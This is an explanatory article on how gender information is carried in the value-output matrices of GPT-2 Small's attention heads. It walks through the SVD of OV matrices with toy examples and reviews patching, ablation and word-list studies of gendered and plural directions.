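# How gender information is represented in the value-output circuits of attention heads

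## Attention heads, value-output matrices and the pronoun task

A language model assigns a score to every word that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one. Some heads carry information about gender. They raise the score of "she" after a sentence about Mary and the score of "he" after one about David. What a head carries is determined by its value-output (OV) matrix, a matrix of learned numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, can split this matrix into separate directions, a few of which favour gendered words.

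Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters (some papers count 117 million) and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. The model is tiny by present standards, but interpretability researchers know it well. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) lists five earlier studies that looked for circuits in GPT-2. A circuit is the subset of a model's components that does a particular job. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025), the most detailed work on gendered directions, uses only GPT-2 Small and describes whether its method scales to larger models as an open question.

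### The residual stream

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. In GPT-2 Small, this vector is 768 numbers long. It starts as a learned representation of the token and its position, and every attention head and MLP adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and later components can read what earlier ones added. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

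An MLP works on one position at a time, and only attention heads move information between positions. In "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't", the name is the second word, and the model predicts the pronoun after the last word. The name can therefore affect the prediction only through at least one attention head, and possibly through a chain of them.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

At each position, a head multiplies the vectors at that position and all earlier positions by a value matrix, W_V, which reduces each vector from 768 numbers to 64. It takes a weighted average of the results and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_O, which expands it back to 768 numbers. The head then adds this vector to the residual stream at the current position.

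Two other matrices determine the weights in that average. A query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and a key matrix turns the vector at each visible position into a key. The dot product of the query and a key measures how strongly the head attends to that key's position, and a softmax function converts these dot products into positive weights that add up to one.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these two halves of a head can be analyzed separately. The query and key matrices matter only through their product, the QK matrix, which determines the positions that the head attends to. The value and output matrices likewise matter only through their product, the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes for any given set of attention weights. They justify this separation with a thought experiment. If we run a model once, record all its attention patterns,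 and run it again with those patterns frozen, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

This holds for the toy models in their paper, which had no MLPs. Their analysis also left out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. GPT-2 has both, so the whole model is far from linear even with frozen attention. But if a single head's attention weights are fixed, its output still depends linearly on the normalised vectors it attends to, apart from a constant.

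The same paper includes an early observation of gender information in attention heads. In models slightly larger than their toy ones, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that "copy" a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps a model pick pronouns and conjugate verbs. These heads don't copy any particular word, so the paper mentions them briefly when discussing what copying means.

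### The OV matrix with its biases

Everything a head writes at a position can now go into one multiplication:

y = νW

Here y is the head's output, W is its OV matrix, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the head's attended input, the attention-weighted average of the vectors at the positions it attends to. Ahmad and colleagues write vectors as rows, so the input stands to the left of the matrix. Elhage and colleagues use columns, so they write the same product in the opposite order.

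There is a complication. GPT-2's value and output steps also add fixed vectors, called biases, and a plain matrix product has no room for them. Ahmad and colleagues fold them in with a standard trick, placing a constant 1 at the front of the input:

ν = [1, Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ]

where xⱼ is the normalised residual stream at position j and αⱼ is the attention weight on that position. The matrix gains one row at the top. That row always meets the 1, so its contents go into the output whatever the prompt. It holds b_V W_O + b_O/12, which is the value bias after its passage through the output matrix, plus a one-twelfth share of the output bias that the 12 heads of a layer have in common. The value bias comes through the averaging intact because the attention weights add up to one.

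The enlarged matrix has 769 rows and 768 columns, but Ahmad and colleagues report that its rank is only 65, so its possible outputs fill only a small part of the 768-dimensional space. The product of W_V and W_O has rank at most 64 because W_V reduces each input to 64 numbers before W_O is applied. The shared output bias adds the other dimension. The value bias can't add one because it passes through W_O, so it stays inside the 64 dimensions that W_O can reach.

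### Singular value decomposition

An OV matrix is hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues count about 2.5 billion entries for a single head when its matrix is expanded to show how each token in the vocabulary affects the score of every other, and they hoped that the right matrix decomposition would help. Ahmad and colleagues use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each with a reading direction, a writing direction and a strength.

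A matrix with two rows is enough to show how it works:

| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| row 1 | 4 | 6 |
| row 2 | −3 | 8 |

Its SVD has two parts. One has strength 10, reading direction u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and writing direction v₁ = (0, 1). The other has strength 5, reading direction u₂ = (0.8, −0.6) and writing direction v₂ = (1, 0). All four vectors have length one, the two reading directions are perpendicular, and so are the two writing directions.

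Multiplying the input ν = (1, 2) by the matrix gives (−2, 22). Adding the outputs of the two parts gives the same answer. The dot product of ν with u₁ is 2.2, and multiplying it by 10 gives a component of 22 along (0, 1). The dot product with u₂ is −0.4, and multiplying it by 5 gives a component of −2 along (1, 0). For the input (2, −1), the dot products are 0.4 and 2.2, and the output is (11, 4). The strengths and the four vectors are the same for both inputs.

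A head in GPT-2 Small works the same way with 65 parts:

y = Σₖ σₖ (ν·uₖ) vₖ

Each term has three factors:

- The writing direction vₖ, or right singular vector, is what the head adds to the residual stream.
- The singular value σₖ is a fixed strength.
- The activation ν·uₖ measures how much of the reading direction uₖ, or left singular vector, the attended input contains.

Training fixes the writing direction, the singular value and the reading direction. The activation is the only factor that varies with the prompt, so any difference in how a head treats Mary and David must appear in the activation.

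A negative activation makes the head subtract a multiple of the writing direction, which lowers the scores of words that a positive activation would raise. The sign is meaningful only relative to the writing direction, because flipping the signs of both uₖ and vₖ leaves the matrix unchanged. The constant 1 in ν also adds a fixed amount to each direction's activation, whatever the prompt. Subtracting one prompt's activation from another's removes this amount, so differences between activations are more informative than their absolute size.

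Ahmad and colleagues label these singular directions by layer, head and order of strength, counting each from zero, so L10.H9.SV0 is the strongest direction of head 9 in layer 10. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads with 65 directions each, for a total of 9,360 OV directions.

### From a direction to a pronoun

Multiplying a writing direction by the unembedding matrix shows which words the direction favours. The result is its token projection, a score for every token in the vocabulary. The projection depends only on the weights, and Ahmad and colleagues call this fixed vector a "logit receptor".

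Suppose that the unembedding matrix in the toy example holds the vector (0.1, 0.3) for "she" and (0.2, −0.1) for "he". The token projection of v₁ is 0.3 for "she" and −0.1 for "he", a gap of 0.4 in favour of "she", while v₂ favours "he" by 0.1. With the input (1, 2), the first part moves the model towards "she" by 22 × 0.4 = 8.8 and the second by another 0.2, or 9.0 in total. With the input (2, −1), the first part moves the model towards "she" by 1.6 and the second moves it towards "he" by 1.1, which leaves a gap of 0.5 in favour of "she".

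That gap is a logit difference, the score of one pronoun minus the score of the other, and it is the usual measure in this literature. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two pronouns' probabilities, so a difference of 1 makes the favoured pronoun about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a difference of 2 about 7.4 times. Many studies subtract the wrong pronoun's score from the right one's, so that a positive value means the model favours the right pronoun, whether the name is Mary or David.

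In a real model, a token projection captures only the direct effect of a direction. Later layers also process the head's output and can amplify or cancel it, and a final layer normalisation rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. Token projections are therefore a better guide to heads near the end of the network than to early ones.

### The tag-question task

The standard test comes from *Identifying a Preliminary Circuit for Predicting Gendered Pronouns in GPT-2 Small*, which began as a weekend hackathon project by Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer. Each prompt is a statement about a named person that stops just before the pronoun in a tag question. For example, the expected next word is "he" after "So David is a really great friend, isn't" and "she" after "So Mary is a very good athlete, isn't". GPT-2 splits "isn't" into two tokens, so the model predicts the pronoun at the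 position of the second token, "'t".

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the project into a larger dataset by filling the original templates with names from the 1,000 most popular for baby boys and the 1,000 most popular for baby girls in 2000. Ahmad and colleagues started from this dataset and added their own examples, ending with 1,000 prompts for training, 155 for validation and 307 for testing.

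Most experiments also need a control prompt to compare with the real one, and the choice of control affects what they measure. Mathwin and Corlouer used sentences of the form "That person is a really great friend, isn't", as did Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. This control explains why the real prompts start with "So". *APP* (2025), a paper on faster ways to find circuits, notes that the filler word makes "So Emily" as long in tokens as "That person", so every later word sits at the same position in both versions.

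One of the hackathon's anonymous judges would have used a name of the opposite gender instead of "that person". Using "that person" removes the name along with the gender cue, so a component that only helps to locate a name will look important too. If Mary is compared with David, both prompts contain a name, which leaves far fewer explanations other than gender for the difference. The judge's control therefore seems better for studying gendered directions. Bhaskar and colleagues swap in the name from a randomly chosen example of the same template. This keeps a name in place but, if the draw ignores gender, will sometimes replace one girl's name with another.

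### What "gender" means in these studies

In the tag-question task, gender is a property of first names. *APP* defines the right answer as the pronoun conventionally associated with the name, and acknowledges that there are exceptions. The model has no other information about the person, so the task tests whether it has learned this convention and can apply it a few words later.

Other studies cue the pronoun with a gendered noun such as "man" or "woman", whose meaning determines the pronoun, or with an outright statement, as in "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because". The cue can also be an occupation. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses sentences that open with "The" and an occupation, and takes the stereotypical pronoun as the answer. An example would be "The nurse said that", with "she" as the answer. A high score means that the model follows the stereotype, since nothing in the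 sentence makes "she" correct. The paper compares these sentences with versions that replace the occupation with an explicitly gendered noun. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) also study gender in GPT-2 Small as a bias that they want to locate and change.

A direction that responds to "Mary" might not respond to "nurse", so evidence about one kind of cue doesn't necessarily apply to another. The scoring is much the same for all cues and compares only "he" with "she", leaving out singular "they" and every other continuation. A prompt can therefore show a clear preference for "she" over "he" even when the model's most probable next word is neither.

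## What experiments on whole heads show

The simplest way to test whether a head carries gender information is to change its output and see whether the model's pronoun prediction changes. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts that differ in their gender cue, such as the same sentence about Mary and about David, and save every head's output from the David run. They then rerun the Mary prompt with one head's output replaced by its output from the David run. If "he" becomes more likely relative to "she", that head's output contains something that differs between the two prompts and affects the pronoun. Repeating this for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads ranks them by their effect on the pronoun.

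### Middle layers and late layers

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were the first to search GPT-2 for gender bias in roughly this way. Their method comes from causal inference, where it separates a treatment's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate. For example, a drug may affect patients' health directly, but it may also give them headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches may affect their health too. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, such as replacing "nurse" with "man", and the intermediate is a head or a neuron. The indirect effect of a head is the change in the model's prediction when the prompt stays the same and only that head behaves as it would on the other prompt. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when the prompt changes but the head behaves as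 it did on the original prompt.

Their measure of bias is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", for example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio of "he" to "she" is 13.1, more than 90 times as high.

Vig and colleagues used sentences like these to study individual neurons. To study heads, they used datasets of sentences with two people and a pronoun, mainly WinoBias. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" links "she" to the nurse, and "was screaming" links "she" to the farmer. They changed "she" to "he", recorded each head's attention weights, and put those weights into the run with "she".

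In GPT-2 Small, most of the effect came from a few heads in the middle layers. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. The three strongest were L5.H10, L5.H8 and L4.H6. On a typical sentence, L5.H10 attends to the occupation that fits the stereotype, L5.H8 to the words just after it, and L4.H6 to the other occupation. A randomly initialised model had no such pattern. Across the GPT-2 models Vig and colleagues tested, the effects of changing heads one at a time added up to within about 11% of the effect of changing them all together, so the heads seemed to work mostly independently.

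None of these three heads is L9.H7, L10.H9 or L11.H8, where Ahmad and colleagues found the strongest gendered directions. But Vig and colleagues changed only the attention weights, which set how much a head attends to each token, so their method can miss some heads that an OV study is meant to find. If a head attends to the name equally whether it is Mary or David, and copies gender information from it, its attention weights are the same in both runs and swapping them has no effect. The tasks also differ, because a WinoBias prompt already contains the pronoun and the model only has to determine whom it refers to.

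Chintam and colleagues patched the outputs of heads instead, and found that most of the important ones were late in the network. They used 5,083 sentences, built from 17 templates and 299 occupations. For each one they made a counterfactual that should reverse the prediction, so that "The nurse said that" became "The man said that". They intervened only at the last position and selected heads in three ways:

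- They patched each head separately and kept the ten with the largest effects.
- They ran the automated circuit discovery method of Conmy and colleagues, which removes a connection between components if patching it changes the gap between the two pronouns' probabilities by less than 0.01.
- They trained a mask, a number from 0 to 1 for each head that determines how far the counterfactual output replaces the original. Training favours masks that change the pronoun as much as possible while involving few heads and disturbing the model's other predictions as little as possible. They called this method DiffMask+.

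Five heads were in the top ten of all three methods, and most of the selected heads were in the last four layers. L9.H7, L10.H9 and L11.H8 are also in those layers, but each layer has 12 heads, so this shows agreement only about layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the late heads move gender information from the occupation to the end of the sentence, after MLPs in earlier layers have enriched the occupation's vector. They think their results differ from those of Vig and colleagues because the datasets differ. The difference between patching attention weights and patching outputs seems at least as good an explanation.

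Chintam and colleagues also tested whether retraining only the selected heads on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns would reduce bias. On CrowS-Pairs, which pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, the original model preferred the more stereotyped sentence 58% of the time. Retraining the DiffMask+ heads reduced this to 55%, while retraining ten random heads from outside the selected sets left it at 58%. On WinoBias, the score fell from 63% to 62% after retraining the DiffMask+ heads and to 61% after retraining the random ones. Heads that matter after "The nurse said that" may therefore have little to do with gender bias in other kinds of sentence. Chintam and colleagues also warn that components behind one form of bias may not contribute to another.

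Mathwin and Corlouer's tag-question task uses first names, while these two studies used occupations, so it matters whether heads that respond to names also respond to other statements of gender.

### Names and stated gender

A master's student tested this in 2026, in a small experiment on GPT-2 Small that has not been formally reviewed. The prompts end in "because", as in "Alice gave Bob the book because". If the words after the pronoun are "was kind", the pronoun should be "she", since Alice is the giver. The model therefore has to track who did what as well as the gender of each name. Twenty prompts used gendered names such as Alice and Bob. Another twenty used names such as Alex and Jordan and stated the gender, as in "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because". The student made the second prompt of each pair by swapping the two names and, in the stated-gender set, also reversing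 the stated gender.

The model was not very good at the task. It favoured the right pronoun on 75% of the prompts with gendered names (average logit difference +0.107) and on 70% of the prompts with stated gender (average +0.574).

Patching ranked L7.H1, L4.H11, L9.H5, L7.H3 and L8.H3 highest for gendered names. It ranked L9.H5, L7.H3, L7.H6, L5.H11 and L8.H9 highest for stated gender. L9.H5 and L7.H3 are on both lists, and L9.H7, L10.H9 and L11.H8 are on neither. The five scores for stated gender were almost equal. The student took this to mean that either the signal is spread over many heads or the longer prompts make patching noisier.

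The student then checked these heads by ablation, which here means setting a head's output to zero to remove its contribution. The table gives the average logit difference after each ablation.

| Heads set to zero | Gendered names | Stated gender |
|---|---|---|
| L9.H5 and L7.H3, on both lists | +0.023 | +0.343 |
| L7.H1 and L4.H11 | +0.082 | +0.265 |
| L7.H6, L5.H11 and L8.H9 | +0.143 | +0.323 |
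| All five from the gendered-name list | −0.038 | +0.359 |
| All five from the stated-gender list | +0.057 | +0.408 |

Ablating the five heads from the gendered-name list moved the logit difference from +0.107 to −0.038, so on average the model then favoured the wrong pronoun. Both values are close to zero, corresponding to odds of about 1.11 to 1 in favour of the right pronoun before the ablation and 0.96 to 1 after it. With fewer heads, the model also tended to fall back on copying names. For example, its top prediction after "Bob helped Alice move because" became "Alice". The logit difference doesn't capture this change because it compares only "he" and "she".

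On the stated-gender prompts, the student reports that the same ablation slightly raised the logit difference, by 0.067, and concludes that GPT-2 Small processes names and stated gender through different pathways. Ablating the heads from the stated-gender list didn't hurt performance on those prompts either, so the student suspects that the computation is spread over more heads or happens in the MLPs.

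The numbers behind this conclusion are inconsistent. A rise in logit difference of 0.067, to +0.359, implies a starting point of about +0.29, as do the other stated-gender ablations. But the reported baseline for these prompts is +0.574. Measured from that baseline, every ablation in the table lowered the logit difference, including the one that supposedly did no harm. The claim that stated gender takes a different route would therefore need a rerun before anyone relied on it. The result for gendered names is unaffected.

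### Heads that favour the wrong pronoun

Patching and ablation measure a head's total effect, including its effects through later layers. Direct logit attribution leaves out those later layers. Like a token projection, it multiplies by the unembedding matrix, but it uses the head's output on a given prompt instead of a fixed writing direction.

The student's results for the five heads on the gendered-name list were:

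| Head | Direct contribution to the right pronoun |
|---|---|
| L4.H11 | +0.656 |
| L7.H1 | +0.086 |
| L8.H3 | −0.010 |
| L9.H5 | −0.539 |
| L7.H3 | −0.790 |

The two heads on both patching lists, L9.H5 and L7.H3, directly favour the wrong pronoun. Yet ablating them made the model worse at gendered names, reducing the average logit difference from +0.107 to +0.023. This could happen if later layers use these heads' output to favour the right pronoun by enough to outweigh the direct effect. L7.H3 has four layers after it that could do this.

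The student suggests that the two heads suppress a competing signal, perhaps a default gender, so that information about who did the action can dominate. Some heads in GPT-2 Small similarly suppress the repeated name when the model completes sentences like "John gave Mary the ball; Mary gave". For the pronoun heads, this is still a guess. L7.H3 attends to the subject and the main verb, for example to "Bob" and "helped" in "Bob helped Alice move because", but we can't tell from its attention pattern what it copies from them. The student lists an analysis of its OV matrix as one of the next steps.

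The student also calls the quantitative results preliminary and wants at least 100 prompts before making firmer claims. Some of the damage from setting a head's output to zero might have nothing to do with gender, because this removes the part of the output that is the same on every prompt along with the part that depends on gender. Later layers may then respond badly to an input unlike anything they saw in training.

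### Whether facts and stereotypes share components

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) examines whether a model uses the same components for factual cues such as "woman" and stereotyped ones such as "nurse". Its benchmark includes many combinations of cue and prediction. For example, the model might have to predict a pronoun from a name, or the word "female" from an occupation. Following earlier work, the paper counts names as factual cues. The experiments used 6,992 of the benchmark's 91,490 examples and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, both far larger than GPT-2 Small.

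Patching every connection in models of this size would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. For each kind of prompt, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's behaviour, then measured how much of the behaviour that circuit recovered on the other kinds of prompt.

Circuits for stereotypes worked well on factual prompts, and vice versa. In Llama, the circuit for predicting a gender word from a stereotyped noun recovered all of the model's behaviour when the cue was a pronoun. Circuits for predicting gender words recovered somewhat more of the behaviour on other prompts that required a gender word (77% on average) than on prompts that required a pronoun (73%).

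Circuits based on names transferred worst. This fits the idea that names may rely partly on their own components, and it is a reason for caution in generalizing from the tag-question task. Good transfer does not by itself show that facts and stereotypes share gender signals, because any circuit that recovers most of a model's behaviour must include components that do general work, such as finding the subject of the sentence. Those components would be useful for both facts and stereotypes even if the gender signals were separate.

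Veloso and Schütze have some evidence against this more innocent explanation. They zeroed the 50 MLP neurons in Llama that contributed most to stereotyped predictions. The probability of the expected word, relative to two alternatives, fell from 68% to 47% on stereotyped prompts, but it also fell from 91% to 80% on factual ones. Ablating these neurons therefore reduced stereotyping but also weakened the association between "woman" and "she". This shows that stereotyped and factual gender associations share MLP neurons, but it doesn't settle whether individual attention heads mix them. In the middle layers, Llama's shared gender circuit ran mainly through attention heads, while Olmo's consisted mostly of connections between MLPs.

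### Gender and relevance in the same heads

Research on search models gives more direct evidence of heads with mixed contents. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) studied five models that turn a query and a document into vectors and score the document by the dot product of the two. Their test set has 118 queries, each with a relevant and an irrelevant document in masculine, feminine and neutral versions. For a query about nursing careers, one version says that nursing is a great choice for women and another says the same for men. Many documents got similar scores in all three versions, but masculine versions tended to score higher than feminine ones.

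Chen and colleagues traced the differences with activation patching and then with path patching, which passes a changed output along only one route through the network. This separates a head's direct influence on a later component from its influence through other heads. The vectors for the gendered words already contained the signal when they entered the first layer, and a few late heads then carried it into the final vector. In the six-layer DistilBERT models, the strongest were L5.H3 and L5.H11, in the last layer, with weaker effects from L4.H1, L4.H5 and L4.H10. In MiniLM, the effect was spread over more heads. These head numbers don't correspond to heads in GPT-2 Small, a different network with a different task.

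To confirm the result, Chen and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over all documents and positions. Unlike setting the output to zero, this keeps its constant part. The gap between masculine and feminine versions shrank, but ablation did not reduce some of the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions. In many of these cases the neutral word was also in the query, for example "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". The neutral version scored higher because it matched the query, and the same heads were involved in the matching. These heads also attended more to words from the query when the document was relevant.

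Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads collect several signals and are not dedicated to gender, but they could still use the heads to control gender. Adding a multiple of the average difference between masculine and feminine activations to the last-layer heads shifted the scores towards one version, and subtracting it shifted them towards the other. They warn that this may also change term matching, unless the gender and term-matching signals lie in perpendicular directions.

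### How much a head's effect can prove

The usual evidence for a head's role may be weaker than it seems. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. None of the prompts involved gender, but the same methods are used to study it. Quirke distinguishes four findings: that removing a head damages the behaviour, that information about the task is readable from the head's output, that restoring the original output repairs the damage, and that moving the output to a different prompt transfers the computation. The fourth is the strongest, and the first three don't imply it.

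In the clearest example, ablating one head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct damaged the model's answers to questions about adding and subtracting times, and restoring that head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. Output from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34, so the head was carrying information about the prompt, but apparently not the instruction to add.

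No head that Quirke tested passed every test, although the complete transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke cautions that these failures do not prove that the heads carry nothing portable. The transfer method recovered known signals in a few favourable settings, but it was not shown to detect a signal strong enough to override an explicit instruction in a real model.

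By this standard, the student's ablations show at most that five heads are necessary for one kind of prompt. Chintam and colleagues have stronger evidence, because patching in output from a different prompt changes the pronoun. But replacing "nurse" with "man" replaces an occupation with a general noun as well as changing the gender. The natural control is to patch in output from "The woman said that". If this changed the preference between "he" and "she" as much as output from "The man said that" did, and in the same direction, the head would be carrying something other than gender. For names, the equivalent control is to patch from one woman's name to another's.

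Even with perfect controls, these experiments couldn't show what inside a head carries the gender signal. Patching replaces all 768 numbers in the head's output, which changes the activations of all 65 singular directions at once. If one direction pushed the logit difference towards "she" by 3 and another pushed it towards "he" by 2.5, patching would measure only the net 0.5 towards "she". A head with one strong gendered direction and 64 irrelevant ones could look the same as a head with a weak gender signal in every direction. Patching also can't show whether, in L7.H3 and L9.H5, the output that directly favours the wrong pronoun is in the same directions as the output that later layers use helpfully.

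## What the weights alone show: directions that favour gendered words

A head's OV matrix is fixed, so researchers can study it without running the model. They take the SVD of the matrix, multiply each writing direction by the unembedding matrix to get its token projection, and sort the vocabulary by score. The top words are those the direction promotes most when its activation is positive. If they are "her", "she" and "herself", the direction may carry gender information.

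In the SVD, the writing directions are the right singular vectors when vectors are rows, as in y = νW, and the left ones when vectors are columns, so it is easy to use the wrong set. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), which uses this method on individual heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, gives the OV matrix in the column order but unembeds the right singular vectors. Taken literally, its formula would list words related to what a head reads rather than what it writes, though this may only be a slip in the notation.

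### Millidge and Black's word lists

Beren Millidge and Sid Black introduced this way of reading weights in 2022, while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. Other researchers had already projected the weights of individual neurons onto the vocabulary. Millidge and Black found that most neurons gave muddled lists of tokens, while singular directions gave much cleaner ones. They worked mainly with the GPT-2 family and decomposed the OV matrices and the MLP input and output matrices.

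Their examples of OV directions come from GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. Many heads seemed to have a broad subject, with each direction covering one aspect of it. In head 10 of layer 22, one direction favours words about writing, two favour words about recordings, two favour words about journals, newspapers and reading, and another favours words about social media, especially Twitter. Head 3 of the same layer has no common subject, but its directions are easy to label as frost, rain, animals, or killing and the undead. Other heads gave lists of punctuation or lists that made no sense. The strongest direction in a head usually favoured very common words.

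None of the examples they discuss is about gender. The closest is a remark that some directions in early layers respond to pronouns, and others to adverbs or numbers.

Millidge and Black also tried to measure how many directions are interpretable. They labelled by hand 40 directions in the input matrix of each MLP in GPT-2 Medium, 960 in total. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top words fitted one theme, and rejected lists that clearly mixed several. The interpretable share rose with depth. They then had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, and used a second prompt to check each label. About 40–50% passed in early layers and 80–90% in late ones.

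These counts are noisy because GPT-3 tended to produce themes for meaningless lists, and the checking prompt only partly corrected this. Manual labelling found the largest share of interpretable directions in the middle of the ranking, while GPT-3 found roughly the same share at every rank, a difference Millidge and Black called a major inconsistency.

A bigger problem for studying gender is that both counts covered only MLPs. They estimated that labelling the top 50 directions of every head in GPT-2 Medium, 19,200 lists in all, would have taken about 100 hours. They say that 70–80% of the top 50 directions in later layers are highly interpretable, but that OV directions often become less coherent after about the 30th. The evidence for attention heads is therefore a large collection of examples, without a measured rate of interpretable directions.

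### Objections to the method

Millidge and Black found no themes when they applied the same procedure to random matrices, so not every matrix produces coherent lists. But a commenter argued that a coherent list may show only that a head's weights reflect which words tend to occur together. Latent semantic analysis, an old technique for searching documents, takes the SVD of a table that counts how often each word occurs in each document. The resulting directions are often interpretable too, even though the table doesn't process anything.

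I think the objection is stronger for topics than for pronouns. "He" and "she" occur in much the same kinds of document, so a direction that favours one and not the other is harder to explain by topic. But the objection still shows why a word list can't establish what a head does with a theme.

Another commenter pointed out that when two singular values are equal, their directions are arbitrary, because we can rotate the pair together without changing the matrix. When the values are only close, a little noise in the weights can mix the directions. Millidge and Black replied that their original plot had made the values look closer together than they were. In the corrected plot, the values fell off roughly exponentially, and none seemed close enough to its neighbour to cause the problem.

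Several people asked whether the SVD could find everything that matters. It can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, and it finds only linear structure. Millidge and Black agreed about the second limit, but defended linear methods as a way to get the easier information first and argued that much of a transformer is close to linear. Good word lists also don't establish whether singular vectors are the right units.

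### Eight directions in GPT-2 Small

Ahmad and colleagues found lists of gendered pronouns in GPT-2 Small. They decomposed the enlarged matrix that includes the biases, so their directions may differ slightly from those of the plain OV matrix. They list eight directions related to gender or number:

| Type | Direction | Singular value | Some of the top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | L9.H7.SV1 | 8.87 | His, his, He, he, himself |
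| Masculine | L11.H8.SV6 | 6.52 | his, His, him, He, he |
| Feminine | L10.H9.SV0 | 9.15 | her, she, She, herself, hers |
| Feminine | L10.H9.SV1 | 7.87 | her, she, herself, She, she |
| Feminine | L11.H7.SV0 | 22.07 | herself, Her, her, hers, She |
| Plural | L9.H7.SV0 | 9.23 | their, Their, they, their |
| Plural | L6.H3.SV30 | 4.64 | they, They, Them, Their |
| Plural | L11.H8.SV23 | 4.32 | their, Their, THEY, THEIR, They |

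Some words appear twice because GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it.

L10.H9 has two feminine directions with almost the same top words, even though the writing directions of a head are perpendicular. This is possible because two perpendicular directions can both point partly towards a third, as north and east both point partly towards north-east. If the vector for "her" lies between the two writing directions, it will score highly on both. The two directions can still respond to different inputs, because their reading directions are also perpendicular.

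L9.H7 and L11.H8 each have one masculine and one plural direction. This fits the early observation by Elhage and colleagues that some heads copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense. However, the two directions in L9.H7 have singular values only 4% apart (9.23 and 8.87), so the objection about mixing applies more strongly to them than to any other pair in the table.

Three of the eight directions are each the strongest in their head. Word frequency alone wouldn't explain why a direction favours "herself" and "hers" but not "he" and "the", although Millidge and Black found that the strongest direction usually favours very common words, and pronouns are common.

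L11.H8.SV23 and L6.H3.SV30 rank much lower, so a search limited to each head's top ten directions would have missed both. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) gives a more general reason to look beyond the top. It compared the singular values of transformer weight matrices with those expected from random matrices, and found signs of learning among the smallest values as well as the largest. That finding doesn't quite cover these two directions, which are nearer the middle of a ranking of 65 than the bottom.

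Ahmad and colleagues label the table as a selection. Its eight directions are less than 0.1% of the 9,360 in the model, and the paper doesn't report how many others have gendered words near the top. We therefore can't infer the balance in the whole model from the three feminine and two masculine directions listed. Seven of the eight also matter in the paper's experiments with learned masks, so the selection probably over-represents directions used in the tag-question task.

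Other work suggests that this list of eight directions is incomplete. In *Traveling Words*, Molina (2023) read the OV matrices of GPT-2 Small in a similar way and labelled one head, numbered 1 in its layer, as dealing with gender words. None of the eight is in a head numbered 1, in any layer.

### Why both ends of the list matter

Flipping the signs of both the reading and the writing direction leaves the matrix unchanged, so the software that computes the SVD can return either version. The choice determines which words rank highest, even though it has nothing to do with meaning.

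For example, the stronger direction in the toy matrix from earlier has a singular value of 10, and the vectors for "she" and "he" are again (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.1).

| | Original signs | Both signs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Reading direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Writing direction | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Score for "she" | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Score for "he" | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Activation for the input (1, 2) | 2.2 | −2.2 |
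| Output | (0, 22) | (0, 22) |

We would call this direction feminine with the original signs, because "she" is the top word, and masculine with the signs flipped, because "he" is then the top word. The head is the same in both cases, and for this input it pushes the model towards "she" by 8.8.

A direction with "his" at the top may therefore lower the model's score for "his". This happens whenever the direction's activation is negative, and both masculine directions in the table have negative average activations on feminine prompts. The three plural directions have negative average activations on both masculine and feminine prompts, so in the tag-question task all three lower the scores for "they" and "their".

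Since either sign is possible, a search that looks only at the top of each list could miss directions with gendered words at the bottom. If the software's signs are effectively random, the search would miss about half of the directions that have gendered words at only one end.

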